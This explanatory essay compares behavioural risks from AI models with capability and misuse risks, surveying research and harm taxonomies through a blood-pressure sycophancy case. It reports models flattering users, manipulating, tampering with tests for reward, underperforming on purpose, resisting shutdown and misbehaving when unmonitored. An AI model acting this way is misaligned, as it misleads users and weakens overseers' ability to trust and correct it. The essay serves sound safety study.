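# Behavioural and dispositional risks from AI models compared with capability and misuse risks

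## Capabilities, dispositions and misuse: the basic distinctions

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge body of text to produce text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. People who work on AI safety speak of capability, misuse and behavioural risks. Capability risks arise from what a model is able to do, such as finding security holes in software. Misuse risks arise when people use a model for harm, as fraudsters do. Behavioural risks arise from how a model tends to behave, without anyone intending harm, as when a chatbot praises a foolish business plan because the user is obviously fond of it. People in the field disagree about how much priority behavioural risks deserve.

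Safety testing has historically focused on capabilities. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) expect models' tendencies to matter more from now on, because models will increasingly have the skill to do dangerous things.

### Persuasion as an example

A capability is something a model can do when someone asks it to and helps it do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a test from philosophy, which is whether the model would reliably succeed if it "tried". A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since it can have one without displaying it.

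A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation. Much of the literature uses the word "propensity", which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as less loaded than "alignment". An affordance is something the model's setting allows it to do. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) gives internet access as an example, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that a model without an email account cannot use its ability to send email. Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm intentionally.

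Persuasion illustrates the differences between capabilities, affordances, dispositions and misuse. A model's ability to change people's minds about a tax is a capability. Giving the model an email account and a list of voters expands its affordances without increasing its skill. A tendency to play on people's fears without being asked is a disposition, while a propagandist ordering the model to frighten voters is misuse.

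Persuasion is not necessarily bad. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion gives the person facts and reasons to weigh. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgement, for example through guilt or false urgency. The paper treats deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs.

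A group at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy studies, participants chatted with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had covert instructions to win them over to one side. Some versions of the model were also told to use particular manipulative tactics. Others had no such instructions and were told not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. An automated judge searched the model's replies for eight manipulative tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they did not.

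The 8.8% figure is the closer of the two to measuring a disposition, but the model had still been given a side to argue for, so the figure doesn't show how often a chatbot manipulates someone who asks for ordinary help. On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between the two versions, even though one gave manipulative replies at more than three times the rate of the other. How often a model manipulates is separate from how well it persuades, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

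They also need different mathematics. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency can be too weak or too strong, and they multiply two such curves:

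P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve rises to a peak and then falls. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% bet is worth $15 on average and the 1% bet only $5, so a model that is too timid or too reckless chooses badly.

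Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. A chatbot that contradicted everyone would not solve the problem, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction or resistance. A tester can check whether a model has more than some amount of a dangerous capability, but for many dispositions the tester must first decide what the right conduct would have been.

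### How training produces dispositions

A model's dispositions come mostly from training, rather than from rules that developers program in. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a sequence of stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of arbitrary text and picks up the habits of the people who wrote it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on curated requests paired with good answers. In preference training, which comes next, people compare answers to the same request and the model learns to produce the kind they chose. Some developers add a stage with automatic rewards, where a program checks the answer, for instance by running code the model wrote.

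Sycophancy is most commonly attributed to the human comparisons used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, these comparisons train a separate preference model to predict which answer people would pick, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that this model scores highly. A rater who holds a mistaken belief may well think the correct answer is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this effect in 15,000 pairs of answers from data collected by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and the researchers worked out which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, the effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance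 of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

Training can amplify a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for an idealised version of the process, in which training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Suppose a user asserts something false and the untrained model agrees half the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, the trained model agrees 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2. But if the untrained model agreed only 1% of the time, training at β = 1 would raise that to less than 3%. Optimisation therefore amplifies an existing leaning, but has little effect where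 the model firmly gives the right answer whatever the user thinks.

Yang and colleagues studied where sycophancy comes from by testing three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every training stage. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the copies taken before preference training already scored at least 92% as high as those taken after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On one benchmark, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, the raw pre-trained models did worst, at 59% to 78%.

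Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, also found that people's preference for agreeable answers was weaker than usually assumed. In three collections of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who was judging and how. When users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to an open website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

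These findings are compatible with the theorem, which describes what happens to a tendency once rewards favour it, not how the model acquired it. But they make it doubtful that better ratings alone would cure sycophancy. Developers also cannot rely on reading through the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on pairs of answers from other models acquired sycophancy from them, although every example looked neutral. Filtering out suspect examples failed unless it removed a large part of the data.

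Automatic rewards involve no human rater for a model to flatter, but they do not guarantee good conduct. Yang and colleagues found that agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in the open model OLMo 3 over the stage with automatic rewards. In Tülu 3, another open model they studied, it rose only from 92.0% to 93.5%, which is a reason to measure each model rather than assume a general rule. The more familiar worry is that a model rewarded when its code passes tests can earn the reward by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used on production models increases reward-seeking, meaning conduct aimed at whatever the grader seems to reward.

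### From flattery to resistance

Sycophancy, the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, is one of the more everyday behavioural risks. Fostering dependence is another. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare fluent chatbots to the faces people see in clouds. Coherent and emotional language gives the impression of a mind, and knowing that the speaker is a program may not dispel that impression. Users can come to depend on such a chatbot without anyone having planned it.

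Cheating on tasks, where an agent takes a forbidden shortcut and reports success, is further along. Deception and resistance to correction come next. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including underperforming on purpose in a test. Resistance to correction means obstructing people who try to shut a model down or change its goals. Researchers call a model corrigible if it tolerates or assists such intervention.

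"Misalignment" is the general term for a model pursuing goals or behaving in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Taken literally, it covers mild cases, such as unintended flattery, as well as severe ones, but many people use it only for the severe ones.

Two people can argue about the priority of behavioural risk while thinking of different things: one of a chatbot that flatters its users, which seems absurd to rank beside biological weapons, and the other of a system that hides its conduct from the engineers responsible for it. Severe behavioural risks have been considered alongside misuse for years. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues named misuse and misalignment as the routes to extreme harm, by which they meant harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also required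 the harm to be extremely large even relative to how widely people use the model. That condition probably excludes most harm from flattery, which is small in each conversation and adds up across a great many.

Whether such damage deserves priority depends on its severity and its prevalence, which people easily confuse. Severity is how bad the harm is when it occurs, and prevalence is how often the harmful pattern occurs among users or conversations. A fault that seriously hurts only one user in 100,000 still hurts 5,000 people in a product with 500 million users, though a rare catastrophe may outweigh that harm.

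Benchmark scores don't measure how common a behaviour is in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, wrote all 3,298 of their test messages to draw out sycophantic agreement, but ordinary users mostly ask for other things. Severity is also hard to judge from a test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to a written dilemma are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do with real tools and a messy inbox.

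### Why the classes overlap

Whether the propagandist's order to frighten voters leads to harm depends partly on whether the model obeys, and obedience is a disposition. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked leading models to argue for things like radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). The models differed in their willingness to comply, and it is hard to believe that their ability to write persuasive text differed as much.

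Shevlane and colleagues drew the same conclusion in 2023, when they listed resistance to malicious users among the things alignment tests should check, alongside power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Work on misuse can also cover a model's dispositions. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks as a capability that people could misuse (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*), but its researchers also measured how often the model manipulates without instructions to do so. A capability, a user's bad intent and a model's willingness can all contribute to the same event, so how the event is classified depends on which of these factors the person classifying it cares about.

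Developers who train models to refuse criminals are already managing a disposition, and they treat it as a serious safeguard because of the harm a malicious user could cause. For models that might cause extreme harm, Shevlane and colleagues went further, proposing that worrying results about either dangerous capabilities or alignment should delay or pause training, or count against release. The dispute is over how far to extend that principle across behavioural risks, which range from resistance to flattery, and whether developers should test for these risks, guard against them and stop releases over them in the same way as for capability and misuse risks.

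## How taxonomies of AI harm are organised

A company can't test for a risk or put someone in charge of it until somebody has listed it. Many of these lists come from taxonomies, which sort harms into classes by some rule. In *The AI Risk Repository*, a review led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) had drawn 1,725 risks from 74 documents by the March 2026 edition. They also found people using the same word for quite different problems. "Privacy", for instance, can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance.

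Existing taxonomies of AI harm differ in how they classify cases like the following. Suppose a woman who takes prescribed tablets for high blood pressure tells a chatbot that she feels fine and wants to stop. The chatbot agrees and praises her for listening to her body. She may feel fine because the tablets are working, and she could have a stroke without them. Nobody intends harm and the chatbot uses no dangerous capability, so the fault is sycophancy, an everyday behavioural risk.

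### Seven ways to divide a risk

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed earlier overviews of catastrophic risk and judged their categories "fairly subjective". Chin's alternative is to describe each risk along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether someone meant the harm.
- Competency: whether the model succeeded at something people don't want, or failed at something they do want.
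- Entity: whether the harm comes from a human, an AI system or the two together.
- Polarity: whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting.
- Linearity: whether the causes form a straight chain or include feedback loops and cascades.
- Reach: whether the harm stays with the people involved or spills over to others.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

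A terrorist's use of a model to help make a biological weapon is easy to classify as intentional, competent and human, with one agent and a simple chain of causes. The blood-pressure case is also easy to classify in some respects, as unintentional and direct. Competency is harder to classify because the chatbot failed to give sound advice but succeeded at pleasing the user, which part of its training may have rewarded. The entity that caused the harm is even harder to classify, because the woman proposed the idea, the chatbot endorsed it and she acted on it.

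These choices matter in practice because Chin links each answer to countermeasures. For intentional harm, these include identity checks on customers, stronger security and the disruption of malicious users. For unintentional harm, they are accountability mechanisms and analysis of why an incident happened. Most of the measures against intentional harm are preventive, while incident analysis can only take place after an incident.

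### Sorting by intent

Much of the early work on AI safety divided harms by whether anyone intended them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. One of its examples is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the job its designers wanted. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) covers deliberate harm and groups it by whether attackers threaten digital, physical or political security. This division classes both the blood-pressure case and a self-driving car misreading a road sign as accidents, though the two have little in common that would help anyone prevent either.

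Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that people who discuss AI risk in terms of accidents and misuse consider only the last step before the harm, when someone abuses the system or the system fails. They added structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the incentives and circumstances of the people around it. If companies make their chatbots more agreeable because users tend to switch to chatbots that agree with them, the cause of the resulting bad answers is partly structural, even though each one looks like an accident.

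The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly the same three-part structure, dividing risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. Systemic risks are harms from the wide adoption of AI across society, including effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy such as emotional dependence and declining skills.

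The woman with high blood pressure belongs under three of these headings, so someone looking for evidence on cases like hers would have to read three chapters. The chapter on manipulation counts sycophancy among the ways AI systems can have manipulative effects. It also covers companion apps whose makers fostered dependence by optimising them for engagement. Neither requires a malicious user, and the chapter acknowledges that some manipulative effects are unintended. The chapter on autonomy also covers sycophancy, as something that impairs people's decisions by giving them biased answers. The chapter on reliability covers misleading medical advice and cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

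Severe behavioural risks are covered better than milder ones. Bengio and colleagues explain that loss of control would require a model with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They distinguish such scenarios from today's unwanted behaviour and refer readers to the chapter on reliability for the latter. This distinction is sensible if the aim is to avoid exaggerating small faults, but it makes flattery and evasion of oversight separate topics, although both may come from training that rewards the wrong thing.

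*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan by Google DeepMind's researchers for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), also considers whether the AI system knew it would cause harm. It describes four areas of risk. Misuse is harm that a user intends, against the developer's wishes. Misalignment is harm that the AI system causes knowingly, against the developer's wishes. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks are harms that nobody intends and that build up slowly enough for people to respond.

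A system causes harm "knowingly" if it could in principle have predicted the reason for the harmful output, because that reason was present in the model or its training. The model need not be conscious or able to put the reason into words. Researchers might find the reason with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. If the reason lay in the outside world, the harm was a mistake. The document's example is an AI system that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Sycophancy counts as misalignment because its likely causes are internal: raters rewarded agreement, and some part of the model infers what the user thinks and adjusts the answer to match.

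In the tablets case, this test can classify the same chatbot reply in three ways, depending on the circumstances. If the woman named her condition, the model very likely had enough information to predict that stopping was dangerous, so its agreement was misalignment. If she only mentioned "my tablets", it may have lacked the crucial fact, and its agreement was a mistake. If she has spent a year consulting the chatbot instead of her doctor, the harm is partly structural, much like the document's example of AI companions that distract people from genuine relationships.

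The distinction is useful because it groups harms by remedy. Retraining might cure a model that has the facts and flatters anyway, whereas a model that lacks the facts needs more information. The paper says its four areas overlap and leave gaps, and does not call them a categorisation. It sets two of them aside, on the grounds that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm and that structural problems need a broader political discussion. Its plan therefore covers the model that flatters despite having the facts, but not the one that lacks them.

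*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also claims that examining a model is enough to assess misalignment, while the other risk areas require looking at the wider setting. This is only partly true of flattery. Testers can find the tendency by examining the model, but they can't tell how much harm it does without knowing, for example, who asks about medication and how many of them act on the answer.

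### Sorting by the kind of harm

Another approach classifies harms less by motive and more by their effects on people. In *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues gave harms of human-computer interaction their own class, alongside classes such as misinformation and malicious use. It covered problems that can arise when people treat a conversational system as a person, for example by relying on it too heavily or trusting it with too much, so harm from an everyday conversation could be classified without identifying a culprit.

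Slattery and colleagues at MIT started with 17,288 records, used machine learning to decide when to stop screening, and found 43 documents that qualified. Experts recommended 31 more. The team then revised an existing taxonomy until it fitted the risks in those documents. The resulting taxonomy groups 24 subdomains into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

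Going by the definitions on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, the blood-pressure case fits at least five of the 24:

- Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes harm from inappropriate use of AI in critical situations such as medical emergencies.
- False or misleading information, which includes physical harm to people who act on false beliefs.
- Exposure to toxic content, which sounds unrelated but takes in unsafe content and advice.
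- AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which includes misaligned behaviour that comes from reward hacking.
- Lack of capability or robustness, which covers unreliable performance in critical applications.

None of the 24 subdomain definitions mentions sycophancy or flattery. Overreliance is probably the closest fit, but it mainly describes the user's mistake of trusting the chatbot too much. The chatbot's mistake, agreeing when it should have objected, is closer to the subdomain on conflicting goals, which also covers AI systems seeking power and spreading copies of themselves.

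Slattery and colleagues allow domains to overlap, so a risk can belong to several of them. This makes it harder to work out how much attention behavioural risk gets. More than 75% of the documents discuss the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, but that doesn't mean three-quarters of taxonomies cover behavioural risk, because the domain also covers misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliable performance and decisions that nobody can explain. Two of its subdomains appear much less often, with 7% of documents covering risks from several AI systems interacting and 3% covering the welfare of AI systems.

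The documents covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. The search also excluded documents about a single category of risk, so it would probably leave out a taxonomy of misconduct by companion chatbots, for example. The percentages therefore describe general-purpose lists and may understate specialist work on behaviour.

The team's other scheme sorts the same risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the risk was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Each criterion has an "other" option for unclear cases. AI systems accounted for 42% of the risks and human decisions for 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks made up 35% each. Most risks (62%) occurred after deployment, compared with 13% before it.

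By these numbers, taxonomies as a group list as much unintended harm as deliberate harm, which is evidence against the complaint that they neglect unintended harm. Unintended harm is a much broader category than behavioural harm, though, since it also includes things like job losses and careless deployment.

The obvious coding for the blood-pressure case is AI, unintentional and after deployment, but someone could dispute all three. Harm that arises from human-AI interaction goes under "other", and both the woman and the chatbot contributed to this harm. Under the scheme, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. When a developer trains a model for user approval, some undeserved agreement is an expected outcome, although strokes are not. The chatbot also picked up the habit of agreeing during training, before deployment, even if the harm occurred later. Slattery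 and colleagues concede that real cases are messier than their codes, and they have not formally tested whether outsiders would code risks the same way.

### Sorting by what the model contributes

The European Commission's code for developers of the most advanced models separates harms from their sources. Its Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances that could give rise to systemic risk, which in EU law means large-scale harm from these models. Manipulation appears among both the capabilities and the propensities, where it is described as a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways.

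A list of sources suits behavioural harm because a single harm can be attributed to more than one source. In the blood-pressure case, a propensity such as misalignment with human intent could combine with several circumstances, including the number of users, the vulnerability of the people affected and the use of a model for something it isn't suited to. The list doesn't include sycophancy. Developers can add it because the list is explicitly non-exhaustive, but no entry prompts them to.

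A source on the list must also lead to a systemic risk. Under Appendix 1.2, such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, roughly those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Yang and colleagues found plenty of sycophancy in small open models, so a developer could argue that sycophancy fails this condition. A regulator might reply that sycophancy from a more capable model is more convincing and reaches more people. Under the code, however, a risk that grows with a model's reach shows only a contributing sign of being systemic. The code also includes public mental health among the examples developers draw on when identifying risks, but not among the four risks every signatory must assess.

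A Chinese framework that Chin describes instead separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its applications. Flattery is an inherent risk insofar as it comes from the model, but its effect on a patient's beliefs seems closer to the framework's "cognitive" risks, which fall under applications.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety report on one of the company's chatbot models, groups risks into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. It puts three closely related things in different classes. Sycophancy is a concerning propensity, listed in the results under "manipulation". The ability to persuade is a dual-use capability. Requests for help with self-harm come under abuse potential, together with requests about weapons.

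How a risk is tested depends on its class. xAI removed the model's safeguards before measuring dual-use capabilities, which gives a better idea of what a determined criminal might get out of it. For propensities, the safeguards were part of what the company wanted to measure, and it says that written instructions to the model reduced sycophancy. In the persuasion test, the model tried to trick another model into saying a codeword and succeeded in 12% of games. In the sycophancy test, a user asked a factual question and added a wrong guess, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen, and the company measured how much the model's accuracy changed. The score was 0.07, which is low, but a model that resists wrong guesses about chemistry can still be sycophantic towards a user who is happy and hopeful about her health.

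xAI's stated reason for tracking propensities is that they may make a model harder to control. Its two main categories of risk are malicious use and loss of control, and the woman's stroke would be neither.

### Taxonomies made for behaviour

Some taxonomies classify harms by the AI's conduct. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang et al., 2025) draws on conversations that users of the companion app Replika had shared online, and sorts the chatbot's harmful conduct into six categories, including verbal abuse, privacy violations and self-inflicted harm. It also records the chatbot's role, which ranges from committing the harm to merely enabling it. This distinction is particularly useful for studying sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot seldom initiates the harm.

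*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Amazon, focuses more on severe risks. It groups the ways a model might pursue its own objectives into seven categories: reward hacking, deception, gaming evaluations, getting round safety controls, sabotaging research, influencing decision-makers and tampering with successor models. These are divided into 20 subcategories. The first is sycophancy, which is listed under reward hacking because a flattering model puts the user's approval ahead of being correct.

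The scheme by Kumarage and colleagues describes the blood-pressure case more exactly than any other. They list avoiding disagreement with users who are factually wrong as a sign of sycophancy, and mention models confirming people's mistaken self-diagnoses among the resulting harms. Other entries in the scheme cover quite different behaviour, such as models disabling their own monitoring or corrupting safety research.

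Whether sycophancy counts as reward hacking depends on its cause. If models learned to agree with people because training rewarded agreement, as the work on human ratings suggests, the label is fair. However, the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found in raw pre-trained models looks more like imitation. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish strategic choices from learned statistical associations. Their categories also overlap, with deliberate underperformance in tests listed under both deception and evaluation gaming.

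### The same conversation in each scheme

The table shows where the blood-pressure case fits. Several of these placements are judgement calls, and another reader might swap some entries between the second and third columns.

| Scheme | Main place for the case | Where else it fits | What has no place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues | Accident | Nowhere | Flattery as a distinct fault |
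| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Structural risk, if competition rewards agreeable chatbots | Flattery as a distinct fault |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Human-computer interaction | Misinformation | The model's tendency to agree |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | AI, unintentional, after deployment | "Other", as human-AI interaction | The origin of the habit in training |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Overreliance and unsafe use | Misleading information, toxic content, conflicting goals, lack of robustness | Sycophancy by name |
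| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misalignment | Mistakes, structural risks | A plan for the case as a mistake or a structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunctions (reliability) | Malicious use (manipulation), systemic risks (autonomy) | Unintended influence as a single class |
| European Commission, Appendix 1.3 | Propensities (misalignment with human intent) | Misinformation, unreliability, number of users | Sycophancy by name |
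| xAI | Concerning propensities | Abuse potential, if she talks of harming herself | Harm to a trusting user |
| Zhang and colleagues | Self-inflicted harm | Misinformation | Advice from chatbots that aren't companions |
| Kumarage and colleagues | Reward hacking (sycophancy) | Nowhere obvious | Flattery with no strategy behind it |
| Chin | None | Nowhere, though the seven dimensions can describe it | Harm short of catastrophe |

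Many of the double entries are compatible because the classes describe different steps in one sequence of events: training rewarded agreement, the chatbot said something false, the woman trusted it, and she stopped her tablets. "Misalignment" refers to an early step and "overreliance" to a late one. Other double entries arise because an outsider may not have the facts needed to choose one class. For example, choosing between misalignment and a mistake requires knowing what the woman told the chatbot.

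Misuse also has this problem to some extent. For a request to make a nerve agent, xAI would test the model's knowledge of chemistry in one class and its willingness to answer in another. The MIT scheme has one subdomain for weapons and another for dangerous capabilities. But all the current general schemes mention chemical weapons by name, so readers can find them quickly. Readers have to know a scheme well to find where it covers bad advice that a chatbot gave in order to be agreeable.

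### What scattering costs

Classifying harms by intent works especially poorly for model behaviour, because the intent often belongs to the people around the model. A model's habit of agreeing with users can please them harmlessly, help a swindler who wants the chatbot to play along, or increase users' engagement with a product in ways that harm them. An intent-based scheme puts these cases in different classes, although one change in training might help with all of them.

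Scattering similar cases across categories can also hide how much harm there is. An analyst using the 24 MIT headings could file a hundred cases like the woman's under five of them and find none of the totals alarming. Slattery and colleagues worry more generally about confusion when people use different names for the same risk.

A fault is easy to leave untested when a taxonomy doesn't name it separately. xAI lists sycophancy separately in its results and published a figure for it. The EU list has no entry for sycophancy, which leaves testing more to the developer's initiative. This evidence is thin, and there are counterexamples. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse but has also tested for manipulation that models weren't instructed to carry out. Naming a fault also doesn't guarantee a relevant test, as the question about sodium bicarbonate shows.

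It can also be unclear who is responsible for a harm that falls between categories. If one team at a company handles reliability and another handles manipulation, each could reasonably think that flattery about medication is the other's job. If the company lists sycophancy as a separate risk, someone at least has to decide which team is responsible for it.

### Different schemes for different users

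A reasonable reply to these complaints is that people need taxonomies for different jobs, and a single one is unlikely to suit them all. An engineer wants to know what to change, so it makes sense for Google DeepMind to group risks by remedy. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and that auditors organise their audits around the seven domains. Regulators could use the causal scheme to decide where to require training for people and where to set technical standards for AI systems. A doctor might only need to know that some patients trust chatbots too much.

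Taxonomies can also divide the risks between them. Bengio and colleagues left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition of their report had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They expect other assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel, to cover the broader concerns. Omitting a risk from one taxonomy does no harm if another includes it and the people who need the information read both.

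The reply works as long as each harm appears in the scheme of whoever can prevent it. In the blood-pressure case, the developers are best placed to act because they can retrain the model. But the schemes that most clearly cover harm to the patient are general surveys by Weidinger and colleagues and by the MIT team. xAI's scheme has no class for such harm, and Google DeepMind's plan covers the case only if the model had the relevant facts. A taxonomy can therefore suit its users and still omit harm to other people.

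One solution would be to keep the existing classes and record behaviour separately. The EU code already lists propensities separately from harms, and Chin's dimensions allow one risk to have several labels. A developer could keep misuse and misalignment as headings and tag every incident in which a model wrongly agreed with a user, whichever heading it came under, so that such cases could be counted. The tags would not show how these cases compare with cyberattacks or biological weapons in likelihood or severity, because a taxonomy need not record either. The MIT repository records neither, although experts have since rated its 24 subdomains.

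## The arguments over which risks should come first

To rank risks, people have to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Shevlane and colleagues based their plan for testing advanced models on how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how inclined it is to do so. Capability tests can include checking whether a model can break into a computer system, and alignment tests can include checking whether it resists being shut down.

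The plan calls for both kinds of test but includes a rule of thumb that puts capability first. Under this rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. They should assume the worst about its dispositions until they have strong evidence to the contrary. The rule works well for biological weapons, which most models have historically been unable to help with much, but it isn't useful for flattery, because every chatbot can flatter.

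### A formula for expected harm

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four uses of the word "risk", one of which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. If a model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

The same idea works for comparing risks from AI models if the probability is split into parts:

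Expected harm = Σ (N × A × D × F × S)

The symbol Σ means that the products for all the different situations are added together. One situation might be a patient asking about medication, and another might be a terrorist asking about a virus. For each situation:

- N is the number of times it occurs in a year.
- A is the chance that the model is able to cause the harm.
- D is the chance that it acts in the harmful way if it is able to.
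- F is the chance that safeguards fail if it does.
- S is the average severity of the harm if they fail.

Misuse risk depends on both a model's capability and its disposition, which here means its readiness to comply with a malicious request. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model how to poison someone, and the model knows the answer. If it complies 60% of the time, 600 of them get help, but if training it to refuse lowers that rate to 2%, only 20 do. Making the model thirty times less likely to know the answer would have the same effect.

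That calculation assumes each person asks once, but a determined poisoner will rephrase the question and try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a good reason to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of rules for testing the company's strongest models, requires capability tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons.

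The formula also shows why capability tests are so useful for some risks. If A is zero, the product is zero, however malicious the user and however weak the safeguards. A developer who can show that a model is no help with biological weapons doesn't need to know much about its dispositions in that area. For flattery, A is about 1, so only the other terms provide useful information.

The probabilities in the formula depend on one another. A model that misbehaves only when it detects that nobody is monitoring it might have a low D, but F would be close to 1 whenever it did misbehave. An engineer who estimated D and F separately and multiplied them would underestimate the danger.

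### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has one billion weekly users, and each week its flattery seriously affects 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100,000 people. If 1 in 10,000 of those people dies as a result, there are 10 deaths a week, or 520 a year.

If a catastrophe that would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, it causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, far more than flattery does. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected number is 100, fewer than from flattery. The expected deaths are equal when the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.052%, or about 1 in 1,900.

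The ranking depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 1 in 1,900, and nobody can measure such a small probability well. The estimate of deaths from flattery is also unreliable. If the same 100,000 people are affected every week, and 1 in 10,000 is their risk of dying over the whole year, flattery causes 10 deaths a year instead of 520. A proper estimate would also exclude people who would have died anyway and subtract any deaths that the chatbot prevented.

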